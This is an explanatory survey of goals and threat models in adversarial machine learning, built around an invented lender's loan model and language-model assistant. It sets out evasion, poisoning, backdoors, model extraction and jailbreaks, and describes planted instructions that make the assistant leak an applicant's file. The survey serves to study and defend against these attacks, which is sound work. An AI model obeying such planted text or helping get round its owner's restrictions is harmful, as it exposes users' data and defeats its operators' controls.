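# Attack Goals in AI Security: Performance, Fairness, Explainability, Privacy and Other Targets

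## What an attack on an AI system is

An attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to make the system behave or reveal information in a way that serves the attacker and that its owner or users did not intend. The field that studies such attacks is called adversarial machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, limits the field to attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. Stealing the password to a server that runs a model also harms an AI system, but the taxonomy leaves this to ordinary computer security because the same theft would work against a payroll database.

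*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces research on attacks against AI systems to 2004, when computer scientists showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam email could get it past a filter and leave the message readable. Spammers were already misspelling suspicious words and padding their emails with innocent ones. In 2005 they began putting the message in an attached image. Filter makers responded with software that extracts text from images, and spammers then added random noise to the images.

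The same invented example is used here for every kind of attack. A lender uses a model to approve or refuse loan applications. To check the model, the lender runs it on 1,000 test applicants for whom the correct decision is known, 800 from demographic group A and 200 from group B. The model makes the wrong decision for 10% of each group, which is 80 applicants in group A and 20 in group B, so its overall accuracy is 90%. The lender tells refused applicants which features of their application counted against them. It also runs a language-model assistant that answers applicants' questions and reads their documents.

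### Training and use

The loan model is a classifier, a program that sorts each input into one of a fixed set of classes, here "approve" and "refuse". *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), whose title stands for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey in security research, describes most models as a function of an input x and a set of parameters θ. The input is usually a list of numbers called features, such as income, debts and years in the current job. The parameters are numbers that determine how the features combine into an output. During training, a learning algorithm runs the model on past applications, each labeled with the right answer, and adjusts θ to bring the model's outputs closer to the labels. The developers then measure accuracy on test data that wasn't used in training. Once the model is in use, θ normally stays fixed, and the model computes an output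 for each new applicant, most often a probability for each class.

Papernot and colleagues point out two limits on what a good test score shows. The score predicts later performance only if the inputs in use resemble the test data, and most attacks break that resemblance, either in training or in use. The score is also an average, so a model can score well while being wrong about almost every input of some rare kind, and an attacker can search for those inputs.

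Developers train a language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large collection of text, much of it from the public internet. They then train it further on example answers and human judgements so that it follows instructions and declines some harmful requests. The company that builds an application on top of the model usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's input. The model receives the system prompt, the user's question and any uploaded document as one stream of text. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the security weaknesses of language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for instructions and data. They compare the problem to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

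An agent is a program that calls a model in a loop. It sends the model a prompt, uses the output to pick a tool such as a web search or a database query, runs the tool, and puts the result into the next prompt. If the lender's assistant could look up files and send emails, it would be an agent, and anyone who could influence the text it produces could also influence which files it looks up and what emails it sends.

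### Where an attacker can act

| Point of attack | What the attacker does there | In the lender's case |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Adds or alters examples, or their labels | Files sham applications that end up in next year's training set |
| Parameters or code | Changes θ, or the software that trains the model | Supplies the lender with a tampered ready-made model |
| Inputs | Alters an input at the time of use | Rearranges an application until it crosses the approval line |
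| Documents the system reads | Plants text in material from outside | Hides instructions in a template letter that other applicants download and submit |
| Queries | Sends many inputs and studies the outputs | Submits hundreds of trial applications that differ by one detail |

Three terms for these moves are common in the literature. Evasion means altering an input at the time of use so that the model handles it wrongly. Poisoning means altering training data or model parameters so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger. The trigger might be a small white square for an image classifier, or an unusual job title for the lender. An attacker who plants a backdoor through the training data has to poison the data first and later submit an input containing the trigger.

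An attacker often cannot directly set the numbers that reach the model. If a lender gets an applicant's total debt from a credit bureau, for example, the applicant can change that number only by changing something the bureau will report. This makes an attack harder but not impossible. Papernot and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers altered images to fool an object recogniser, printed them, and fed photographs of the printouts to the model, which still got them wrong.

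Training data can be easy for an attacker to reach. For large generative models, one organisation may gather the data, a second train the model and a third build the application, so each depends on work it did not supervise. Some publishers distribute a training set as a list of web addresses rather than a file. Vassilev and colleagues explain that an attacker who buys some of the domains on the list can replace their contents before the next developer downloads them.

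### Accidents, and attacks by AI systems

The 100 errors in the lender's test are not attacks, because nobody set out to cause them. Vassilev and colleagues exclude flaws that cause failures without an adversary from their subject. An adversary changes which failures occur and how often. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) consider a system that fails on one input in a billion. A tester who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing any failure. An attacker instead searches for a failing input and, after finding it, can use it every day. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, calls for adversarial testing in addition to tests for natural failure for much the same reason. If a powerful adversary tries hard to make a system fail and cannot, that is also strong evidence that the system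 will not fail by chance.

Attacks that use AI systems are a separate subject from attacks on them. When a criminal uses a language model to find holes in a bank's software, the model is the instrument and the bank is the target. The two subjects overlap in at least two cases. The criminal may first have to get round restrictions that the model's owner has put on such help, which is itself an attack on an AI system. Or an attacker may hijack somebody else's agent and use its access to harm a third party. Hijacking the agent is an attack on an AI system, while using it to harm the third party is an attack by means of one.

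### The threat model

A threat model describes an attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. The goal is the condition that must become true of the system, or of what the attacker knows, for the attack to succeed. Goals range from wrong answers and lost service to leaked secrets and forbidden uses. Authors differ on where knowledge ends and capability begins. This report follows *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), which defines knowledge as whatever the attacker knows or has access to, and capability as whatever the attacker can alter. Papernot and colleagues also count some of the attacker's information as capability.

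Biggio and Roli divide an attacker's knowledge into four items: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. An attacker with white-box access has all four. Few real attackers have this much access, but assuming it lets a tester estimate the worst case. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. That is often enough to fool a classifier, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Grey-box cases fall between the two. For example, an attacker might know which features the lender uses and what type of model it runs, but have neither its data nor its parameters. This attacker can collect similar data, train a substitute model, develop an attack on it, and then try that attack on the real model. Such attacks often work on the real model too, because different models trained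 for the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between classes.

Even a "black-box" attacker knows something about the target system, though the term can suggest otherwise. Biggio and Roli give the example of a malware detector that watches what programs do when they run. Padding a malicious program with code that never runs would not affect this detector, so even a "zero-knowledge" attacker has to know roughly what kind of feature it uses. Similarly, everyone who applies for a loan knows that income affects the decision.

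The label's second weakness is that it doesn't separate what an attacker knows about the model from what the deployed system returns. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that exploit a model's explanations, treats the two separately. It cites work in which the parameters stayed hidden but each answer came with a gradient, a list of how much the output would change if each feature changed slightly. An attacker can learn far more from a gradient than from a bare "approve" or "refuse", so "black-box" understates this access, while "white-box" wrongly implies that the attacker has seen the parameters. The lender's reasons for refusal reveal the same kind of information less precisely, and any threat model for the lender should list them.

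An attack is only meaningful if the attacker's capabilities are limited. Carlini and colleagues note that an attacker with no limits could flip bits in the model's parameters, or change a picture so much that it really does show something else. Researchers who study image classifiers therefore usually require the altered input x′ to stay within a small distance ε of the original x. Under one common measure of distance, no pixel may change by more than ε. The right limit depends on the task. A malware writer, for example, does not care how much of the file changes as long as the program still does its damage.

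For a defender, the most important assumption is what the attacker knows about the defence. Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule from cryptography under which the designer assumes that the attacker knows how the protection works and keeps secret only something small and replaceable, such as a key. They consider tests against attackers who are unaware of the defence nearly worthless, and ask for adaptive attacks, which the tester designs with knowledge of the defence.

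They also argue that nobody can properly test a security claim without a threat model, because either no experiment could contradict the claim or a trivial one would. The same holds for claims about attacks. *Physical AI* warns against comparing success rates across threat models, because a planted backdoor that produces one chosen action and a sticker that only makes a robot worse at its task measure different risks. A 90% success rate for the first and 60% for the second would not make the first attack more dangerous.

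### Goal and side condition

The parts of a threat model fit into one line of notation, which is this reference's own:

choose an allowed action a to maximise G(a), while keeping S(a) ≤ a set limit.

The action a is anything within the attacker's capability, such as editing an application, adding fake training records or sending a series of queries. G(a) measures how far the action achieves the goal. S(a) measures the side condition, which is whatever the attacker must leave unchanged or keep below a limit. Some attacks have several side conditions. The attacker's knowledge affects how well they can predict G and S before acting.

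Similar formulas are common in the field. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a study of malware detection on Android phones, scores an attack by an objective function over a set of permitted modifications. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, treat removing a watermark from an image or text as a search for the transformation most likely to succeed, given a minimum similarity to the original and a maximum cost. The standard measure of evasion that Carlini and colleagues set out also has this form. For an input x with correct label y, it is the largest loss L(f(x′), y) over all x′ within distance ε of x, where the loss is the size of the error in the model f's output. The tester then averages this figure over many inputs. In the notation here, a is the choice of x′, G is the loss, S is the distance and ε is the limit.

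Finding the true maximum is usually intractable. Testers run the best attacks they have and report the worst result for the system, which shows that it is at least that vulnerable. If these attacks achieve little, the system may be robust, or the search may just have been weak.

An applicant whom the lender's model ought to refuse may want to be approved. The action is a set of edits to the application, G is the model's probability of approval, and S is the number of false statements that a routine document check would expose, with a limit of zero. Someone else may want to find out whether a neighbour's file was in the training data. The action is then a series of queries, G is the accuracy of the resulting guess, and S is the number of queries, which has to stay below the level at which the lender's staff would notice. Changing the goal changes both G and S. *Security Evaluation of Pattern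 Classifiers under Attack* (2017) describes a similar pair of cases, in which one attacker wants a filter to pass as many malicious samples as possible and another wants to obtain a particular user's biometric data with as few queries as possible.

Neither of the lender's two attackers changes the model. If the lender repeated its test on the same 1,000 applicants after both attacks had succeeded, it would find the same 100 errors, still 10% in each group.

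## What counts as a goal, and how goals are listed

The lender's test missed both attacks because it measured accuracy, which neither attacker was trying to change. To detect an attack, a tester has to check whether its goal has been met. A goal is a condition such as "the model approves my application" or "I know whether my neighbour's file was in the training data". A well-stated goal allows a yes-or-no check, which Wang and Luan write as a verification function V that outputs 1 if an attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, which equals the average of V over all attempts.

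In Wang and Luan's general formula, the attacker maximises the probability that V equals 1. For watermark removal, however, they describe V as a detector that checks that the watermark is present, so maximising its output would preserve the watermark, the opposite of the attacker's goal.

A yes-or-no check can also hide how fragile a success is. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) considers a detector that scores each sample and labels it malicious if the score is zero or higher. An attacker could stop altering a malicious file once its score is just below zero, but the defender could then catch the file by lowering the threshold slightly, which would cause more false alarms. Biggio's team therefore assume a smarter attacker who pushes the score as low as possible. In this case V checks whether the score is below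 zero, while G(a), the measure of how far an action achieves the goal, is the distance below zero.

### Technique, motive and harm

A technique is a way of bringing the condition about, a motive is the attacker's reason for wanting it, and harm is the damage people suffer as a result. Suppose a refused loan applicant lengthens the job history on his application because he needs money to repair his roof, and he means to repay the loan. Another makes the same change but plans to disappear with the money. Both use evasion to get the model's approval, so one test covers both. Their motives differ, and the lender loses money only to the second applicant. Motive still matters to the lender because it affects who is likely to try an attack and how much effort they will make.

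Published lists do not always distinguish goals from motives. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) defines an attacker's objectives as "ultimate goals or motives". *Large Language Model Adversarial Landscape Through the Lens of Attack Objectives* (Wang, Walter and colleagues, 2025) presents its list as a guide to attackers' motivations, and includes membership inference (deciding whether a particular record was in the training data) among the motivations for breaching privacy. But membership inference is a goal that attackers can share while having different motives, as when a woman's insurer, lawyer and former husband might each have their own reason to find out whether her record was in the data.

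Chang and colleagues treat harm separately, in a second list of 25 kinds of harmful content, such as hate speech and unauthorised medical advice. They note that a system may produce such content without any attack. An attack can also succeed without causing harm, as when researchers fool their own copy of a model.

### Artists, faces and copied models

Some artists object to companies collecting their pictures from the internet to train image generators. An artist can alter her pictures before she posts them, changing the pixels too little for viewers to notice but enough to mislead a model that trains on the copies. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues' survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) would class this technique as input modification, which means changing the training inputs but not their labels. The survey describes a similar attack called Shadowcast, which targets models that process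 both images and text, using poisoned image-text pairs that look normal to a person.

By the definition used here, the artist's goal is a condition of the model, for instance that a generator trained on her pictures imitates her style badly. A tester could check this by training one model on the altered pictures and another on the originals, and comparing their imitations. Stopping the scraping is her motive, though she may call it her goal. She could achieve either without the other. The generator might imitate her badly while the company goes on scraping, or companies might avoid her site because they have heard about poisoning, even though her pictures have never damaged a model.

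This fits the definition of an attack, since the artist deliberately makes the system behave in a way that serves her and that its owner did not intend. Many people would still object to the word, because the pictures are hers and the company took them without asking. The definition does not settle who is in the right. A developer who wants to clean its training data faces the same altered pixels whether they come from an artist or a competitor. Motive matters more when the developer looks for a remedy, because it could leave out the artist's pictures or pay her for them, but neither would do much about a competitor.

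Papernot and colleagues' *SoK* describes an experiment in which researchers printed a pattern on glasses frames that made a face-recognition model misidentify the wearer. The survey lists the experiment under two kinds of attack, those that cause any wrong answer and those that cause a wrong answer of the attacker's choosing. These are different goals, because someone hiding from a stalker needs only to go unrecognised, while an intruder at a door with a face scanner needs to be identified as a particular employee.

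A shoplifter on a store's watch list has the same goal as the woman hiding from her stalker, and could wear the same glasses. A test of the camera would give one success rate for both. From it, the operator would learn how often the glasses work, but not whether the operator ought to defeat them.

The third case is an attacker who copies the lender's model only to test a fraudulent application on the copy in private. Model extraction means copying a model's behaviour, or recovering its parameters, through access to its outputs. Vassilev and colleagues note that it is often a step toward other attacks rather than an end in itself, and Wang and colleagues call it a dual threat, to the developer's property and to the model's later security. This attacker has two goals, first to make a copy that agrees with the original and then to get the lender to approve the application.

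The later goal determines how closely the copy must match the original. A rival lender who wants to use the copy in business needs it to agree with the original on all kinds of applicants. The fraudster needs agreement only on applications like his own. Suppose his copy agrees with the original on 70% of the lender's test applicants overall, but on nearly all of those who resemble him. A tester who reported only the 70% might call the extraction a failure, even though the fraudster got what he needed.

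Vassilev and colleagues point out that preventing extraction can also weaken the attacks that depend on it. But the fraudster can instead train a substitute on similar data without querying the lender's model, so a lender that has made its model hard to copy would still have to test whether fraudulent applications get through.

### Lists that start from security violations

Computer security traditionally sorts violations by whether they damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Barreno and colleagues applied this approach to machine learning in papers published in 2006 and 2010, and Huang and colleagues later extended their scheme. Biggio and colleagues summarise the scheme as classifying an attack by its influence, its security violation and its specificity. Influence is whether the attacker can affect training or only the inputs the system receives in use. Specificity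 ranges from targeted (getting one particular spam email through) to indiscriminate (getting any spam through).

The violation can be one of three kinds. An integrity violation gets malicious samples accepted as legitimate. An availability violation causes so many errors, both missed attacks and false alarms, that normal operation breaks down. A privacy violation reveals confidential information. Biggio and colleagues illustrate the first two with a program that detects malicious PDF files. An attacker can violate integrity by adding harmless PDFs with malicious features to the program's training data, so that it learns to let malicious files pass. Adding malware with features common in harmless files can instead violate availability, because the program learns to block harmless files.

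In 2014 they wrote that availability attacks made only at the time of use were possible in some applications but not of interest at the time. Vassilev and colleagues now list energy-latency attacks, which need only query access and have worked against both image and language models. Barreno's scheme included a category for such attacks years before researchers took much interest in them.

Papernot and colleagues add privacy to confidentiality, integrity and availability, then group the four into pairs. Attacks on confidentiality and privacy extract information, such as a valuable model or the medical records it was trained on. Attacks on integrity and availability change what the system does, often by the same methods.

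Integrity and availability are hard to separate in this scheme. An intrusion detector may raise an alarm only when its confidence passes a threshold, so an attacker can silence it by lowering that confidence. Papernot and colleagues discuss this under integrity, but they also list lower confidence as a possible aim of an availability attack. In another of their examples, an attacker makes a self-driving car misread the scene and stop at once. If the car is on a highway, it also blocks traffic, which they class as a denial of service. They add that availability is ill defined for a model in isolation and makes sense only for the system around it.

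Vassilev and colleagues use three goals for systems that make predictions and add a fourth, misuse enablement, for systems that generate content.

| Goal | Definition | In the lender's case |
|---|---|---|
| Availability breakdown | Denying other users timely and reliable access to a system's service | Sending the assistant requests that take so long to compute that other applicants get no answer |
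| Integrity violation | Making a system misperform against its intended objectives and produce outputs that serve the attacker | Getting approval for an application that the model ought to refuse |
| Privacy compromise | Gaining restricted or proprietary information about the training data or the model, or sensitive material that a generative system can read | Finding out whether a neighbour's file was in the training data |
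| Misuse enablement | Getting round the restrictions an owner has placed on what a generative system may be used for | Getting the assistant to write a forged payslip |

Privacy here includes what computer security usually calls confidentiality, so a company's secret parameters fall in the same class as a patient's records. Misuse involves getting around technical restrictions, such as a system prompt or the training that teaches a model to decline some requests. Vassilev and colleagues do not divide misuse by what the attacker wants to produce, because the same methods often work for different kinds of misuse. Their index of attacks has a fifth main heading, supply chain attacks, which is a route into the system rather than a goal.

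### Lists that start from desirable properties

A list of goals can also start with the properties a trustworthy system should have. It should perform well, treat groups fairly, explain its decisions truthfully and keep private data private. An attacker can try to damage each of these properties, which gives four classes of attack: on performance, fairness, explainability and privacy.

Lists of this kind grew more out of research on trustworthy AI than out of computer security. *A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2022) summarises 380 papers, most of them on how to keep models working when conditions change or somebody interferes. It treats fairness and explainability as neighbouring fields, and some of the work it covers examines whether fairness measures and explanation methods still work under interference. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues discussed fairness and explanations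 only as things that defenders try to provide.

The word "performance" is ambiguous in lists of goals. Tocchetti and colleagues found authors using it for accuracy, robustness, running time and precision. An attack on the loan model's performance could therefore make its outputs wrong or only slow it down. Vassilev and colleagues would count these as different goals.

Zhao and colleagues sort poisoning attacks by impact into attacks on performance, robustness and fairness. In their survey, an attack's "objective" instead means the part of the training data it changes, and its "goal" means whether it is untargeted, targeted or a backdoor. An attack on robustness, in their sense, leaves the model accurate on ordinary inputs but makes it easier to fool later. If somebody attacked the lender's model this way, it would still make 100 errors in the test on 1,000 applicants.

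Poisoning can also affect privacy, which the three impacts do not cover. Wang and Luan cite work in which poisoned training data made membership inference easier. The survey's headings also overlap. Zhao and colleagues describe a targeted attack that lowers a model's accuracy for a chosen subpopulation and preserves it for everyone else. If the subpopulation were a demographic group, this would also be an attack on fairness.

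Chang and colleagues list 19 objectives, divided into 40 techniques and 112 more specific subtechniques. Some are outcomes an attacker might want for their own sake, such as model theft, data privacy violations and loss of availability. Others are techniques. For example, the objective "Jailbreak", which means getting a model to ignore its restrictions, has only one technique, also called "Jailbreak". "Supply chain compromise" is a route of attack, and "multi-modal risks" refers to a kind of input. None of the 19 concerns fairness or explanations, even though the framework defines AI safety partly as fair and transparent behaviour. The numbering is inconsistent (Objective 2 is data theft in the main text and jailbreak in the appendix), so the objectives are better cited by name.

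The lists of 2025 and 2026 disagree most visibly about biased decisions and jailbreaks.

| List | Main classes | Biased decisions | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues | Availability, integrity, privacy, misuse | No class of their own | Misuse |
| Wang and colleagues | Privacy, integrity, availability, misuse | Integrity | Misuse |
| Wang and Luan | Privacy, integrity, availability | Integrity | Integrity |
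| Zhao and colleagues | Performance, robustness, fairness | Fairness | No class of their own |
| Chang and colleagues | 19 objectives | No class of their own | A class of their own |

### Are attacks on fairness and explanations integrity violations?

The case for treating them as integrity violations is short:

1. An integrity violation makes a system misperform against its intended objectives.
2. Fair treatment and truthful explanation are intended objectives.
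3. So an attack that damages either of them is an integrity violation.

If the first premise covers every intended objective, the argument proves too much. The lender's objectives include answering applicants on time, keeping their files secret and having the assistant decline to forge payslips. Availability breakdowns, privacy compromises and misuse would then all be integrity violations, and Vassilev and colleagues' four goals would become one.

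Keeping the four apart requires a narrower reading of integrity. The obvious choice is to limit it to objectives about the content of outputs. That excludes slow answers but still covers biased decisions and false explanations, which suits the argument. However, it also covers jailbreaks, since a forged payslip is an output the lender did not want. Wang and Luan accept this and class jailbreaks under integrity. Vassilev's team give misuse its own class, so they already separate one kind of unwanted output from the rest. Giving fairness or explanations a separate class would be no greater a departure.

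The wording of the definition raises a smaller problem for explanations. For predictive systems, Vassilev and colleagues refer to forcing a system to produce predictions that align with the attacker's objective. An attacker who changed only the reasons given to loan applicants, and none of the decisions, would not have changed any prediction, so this wording may not cover the attack. For generative systems, the definition refers to "output", which would include the reasons. This broader wording fits the lender better because applicants rely on the reasons as well as the decisions.

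The second premise fails where nobody set the objective. Suppose the lender's contract with its supplier requires only 90% accuracy, and the model's error rate is 10% in both groups. An attacker then poisons the training data, and the new model makes 60 errors among the 800 applicants in group A (7.5%) and 40 among the 200 in group B (20%). The total is still 100 errors, so accuracy is still 90% and the model meets the contract.

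The lender always wanted the right decision for every applicant, and at least 20 people in group B now get a wrong decision who would have got a right one before. But ordinary retraining also moves errors from one applicant to another. This attack differs because it moved errors from one group to the other, and an objective about individual applicants does not mention groups. The stronger argument for counting fairness as an objective is that some objectives hold without being written down. If the law forbids a lender to treat groups this differently, fair treatment was an objective whatever the contract said. Someone still has to choose a measure of fairness, because error rates could be equal while all the errors in group A were wrongful approvals and all those in group B were wrongful refusals.

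Tocchetti and colleagues found no agreement on how to define fairness and explainability as fields, or on what their aims are. A developer who looks to the research literature for the missing objective therefore has to choose among competing versions.

Whether a system misperforms also depends on whose objectives count. Vassilev and colleagues define misuse in terms of what the system's owner intends, but they define integrity in terms of intended objectives without saying whose. If a manager at the lender alters the explanation software so that refusal letters never mention a feature the lender wants to hide, the software does what its owner wants. It misperforms only if the objectives of applicants or regulators also count. The manager's act is still an attack in the sense used here, because it serves him and deceives the applicants who use the system.

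So the argument holds if integrity means the correctness of the system's outputs and a stakeholder has made fairness or truthful explanation one of the system's objectives. Both conditions will often be met, and Wang and Luan, and Wang and colleagues, are then right to classify biased outputs under integrity.

A label such as "integrity" can be correct but too coarse to help the defender. An attacker who wants the loan model to fail in general tries to lower its accuracy. An attacker who wants it to fail group B may need to keep overall accuracy steady so that nobody investigates. Accuracy is the goal G in the first attack and the side condition S in the second. A lender that watches only overall accuracy will catch the first attack but miss the second, which leaves accuracy at 90%. To find the second, the lender has to compare the model's results across groups. To find false explanations,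 it has to compare the stated reasons with what the model used.

Coarse labels can be useful too. Splitting Vassilev and colleagues' misuse class into forged payslips, malware and hate speech would add entries, but an attacker gets round the restrictions in much the same way for all three. Fairness is different because an attack on it may not show up in overall accuracy at all. It makes sense to split a class when its members need different measurements, so fairness and explanations each deserve their own entry, under integrity or beside it.

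### Overlaps and gaps

Vassilev and colleagues draw each goal as a separate circle, surrounded by the techniques that serve it. Several techniques appear around more than one circle because the same technique can serve different goals. Their index lists prompt injection, in which an attacker uses text to override a language model's instructions, under all four goals. One planted sentence could make the lender's assistant hang, give false advice, reveal a customer's file or write something forbidden, depending on the instruction it contained.

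A technique can have several entries, and the goals themselves also overlap. If hidden text in a template letter makes the assistant email an applicant's file to a stranger, the stranger has gained restricted information, which is a privacy compromise, and the assistant has misperformed in a way that serves the stranger, which is an integrity violation. A tester who has to choose one class will lose information, so it is safer to write a separate V for each condition and record every V that equals 1.

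Assigning each attack a single goal can distort a whole list. Wang and Luan match ten attacks to the security objectives they commonly target, with five under privacy, five under integrity and none under availability. They list data poisoning only under integrity, while Vassilev and colleagues also list it under availability. A reader who took Wang and Luan's table as complete would not learn that poisoning can also make a system useless.

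No list of attack goals can safely be called complete. Vassilev and colleagues say that their terms and definitions are not meant to be exhaustive, and they have already added a goal because of generative systems. Chang and colleagues cite that caveat as a limitation and call their own framework the most comprehensive so far, but their 19 objectives have no entry for fairness, one of only three classes of impact in Zhao and colleagues' survey.

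The longer list covers some attacks that shorter ones miss. Under availability, Chang and colleagues include attacks that run up the owner's bill. For example, someone could send the lender's assistant thousands of expensive requests while every other applicant still got a prompt answer. The lender would lose money, but none of the four definitions clearly covers this attack, because it doesn't deny anyone timely access, reveal a secret, get round a restriction or make the assistant give a wrong answer. Its success condition is still easy to write down: the lender's computing bill for the month exceeds a chosen sum.

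## Attacks on performance: wrong, slow or unusable answers

Attacks on the system's performance can do different kinds of harm. A fraudster might get one bad loan approved, which makes a single answer wrong and delays nobody. A competitor might make the model so inaccurate that the lender stops using it. Another attacker might run up the lender's computing bill, which may leave every answer correct and on time.

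| Goal | What the attacker maximises | What the attacker limits or keeps unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| A chosen wrong answer | The probability of that answer on a particular input | The change to the input, or the model's answers to everyone else |
| General inaccuracy | The average error over everyone's inputs | The number of training records altered |
| Excessive time or cost | Seconds, energy or tokens per answer | The length of the input or, in some attacks, the answer itself |

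Of these, the lender's accuracy test would reveal only general inaccuracy.

### Evasion

In the untargeted form of evasion, any answer other than the correct label y will do, so the attacker looks for the altered input x′ with the largest loss:

maximise L(f(x′), y) over all x′ within distance ε of x.

In the targeted form, the attacker wants one particular wrong label t, and makes the model's output match t as closely as possible:

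minimise L(f(x′), t) over the same x′.

Vassilev and colleagues mention a well-known case in which a model classified altered stop signs as speed limit signs. An untargeted attack would have succeeded with any wrong label, such as "tree". Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so at the same ε the best untargeted attack succeeds at least as often as the best targeted one. The two forms coincide for the lender's model because it has only two classes, so the only wrong answer to a bad application is "approve".

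An attacker can find x′ by using the gradient of the loss, which shows which way to move each feature. Suppose the lender's model used only two features, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and approved anyone whose score, 2 × income − 3 × debt, was above zero. An applicant with an income of 0.5 and a debt of 0.4 scores −0.2, so the model rejects him. If he can change each feature by at most 0.1, his best move is to raise income to 0.6 and lower debt to 0.3. This raises his score to 0.3, and the model approves him.

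The attacker moved every feature by the full amount allowed, in whichever direction increased the loss. This is the fast gradient sign method, x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L), where ε is the amount allowed and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input x. Changing two features shifted the score by 0.5. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, so changes too faint to see can add up to a large shift in the score.

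In a neural network, the gradient changes from point to point, so one big step can fail to cause an error. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps. After each step, it moves x′ back to the nearest permitted point if x′ is further than ε from x, then recomputes the gradient.

### Adversarial training

The most widely studied defence is to train the model on inputs that an attacker has already altered. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the aim as a min-max problem:

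minimise over θ the average, over all examples (x, y), of [the maximum of L(f(x′), y) over x′ within distance ε of x].

The inner maximum is the untargeted evasion attack. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the developer lowers the loss on the attacker's best input instead of on the original. For each batch of training examples, the developer runs projected gradient descent against the current model to alter each example, then adjusts θ to reduce the loss on the altered versions. Each adjustment changes the model, so the developer has to run the attack afresh for the next batch, which requires several extra passes through the network.

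If the inner maximum were small for every input, no permitted change could fool the model. Projected gradient descent cannot prove that the maximum is small, because it may miss an x′ with a higher loss. Mądry and colleagues therefore ran the search from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The searches ended at different altered images with very similar losses, and they conjectured that no attack based on gradients alone would do much better.

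Their best model for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, classified 46% of test images correctly under their strongest attack. The conjecture has held up fairly well. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests such models with a common set of attacks, now lists the paper's entry at 44.04% and four other published defences at less than 2%.

Adversarial training protects a model only against the kinds of changes the developer included in training. A face recognition model trained to withstand faint noise may still fail when someone wears patterned glasses. The training objective also has no term for time or computation, so it doesn't train the model to process awkward inputs quickly.

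### Robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right after an attacker has tried to alter each one within the limit. For evasion, testers usually compute the attack success rate only over inputs the model originally got right, because an attacker gains nothing by attacking an input the model already gets wrong.

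The lender's model made 900 correct decisions on 1,000 test applicants. If an attack flips 450 of them, its success rate is 450 out of 900, or 50%, and the model's robust accuracy is 450 out of 1,000, or 45%. In general:

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

A poor model under a weak attack could also have a robust accuracy of 45%, if its clean accuracy is 50% and the attack's success rate is 10%. A tester should therefore report at least two of the three figures.

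Both measures are calculated as if every input were attacked, but a creditworthy applicant has no reason to turn an approval into a refusal. Suppose 300 of the 900 correct decisions were refusals, and the attack flipped 240 of those and 210 of the 600 approvals. The overall success rate is still 50%, but the lender needs the rate for fraudsters, which is 80%.

Image classifiers have the longest record of such tests. The leaderboard's standard attack is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four methods. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, meaning that each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 8. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects the results of all 186 hardened models on four of the leaderboard's tracks. Thirty of these models are for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The table combines the paper's ImageNet averages with individual entries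 from RobustBench, including some from its list for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The success rates are calculated with the formula above.

| Model and test | Limit ε | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 94.78% | 0% | 100% |
| Best hardened model, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 21% |
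| Best hardened model, CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 43% |
| Average of 30 hardened models, ImageNet | 4/255 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 36% |

The best CIFAR-10 model, from 2024, has a robust accuracy almost 30 percentage points higher than Mądry's model. Faint adversarial noise still makes it misclassify 26% of test images, compared with 6% without an attack. The typical hardened model does much worse. Bunzel found an average robust accuracy of 53.44% across 98 CIFAR-10 models. Hardening also has side effects, including lower accuracy on clean images.

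These figures can only fall as attacks improve. The second-place model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but an attack suited to its defence lowered its score to 73.10%.

### Poisoning, by its effect

An attacker who poisons a model has to decide whose answers should go wrong.

Indiscriminate poisoning aims at everyone's. After such an attack the lender's retrained model might make 300 errors in the test instead of 100. The attacker chooses a set of poisoned records P to

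maximise L(test data; θ\*), where θ\* is the result of training on the clean data together with P.

Zhao and colleagues call this bilevel optimisation, because one optimisation problem (training) sits inside another (choosing P). Solving it exactly would mean retraining the model for every candidate P, so attackers approximate the solution. A cruder method is label flipping, in which the attacker marks good borrowers as defaulters and vice versa. Zhao's team class indiscriminate poisoning as an attack on availability, since it makes the system less usable for legitimate work. A routine accuracy test will reveal an attack that greatly reduces accuracy, but a competitor may not mind if she only wants the lender to withdraw the model.

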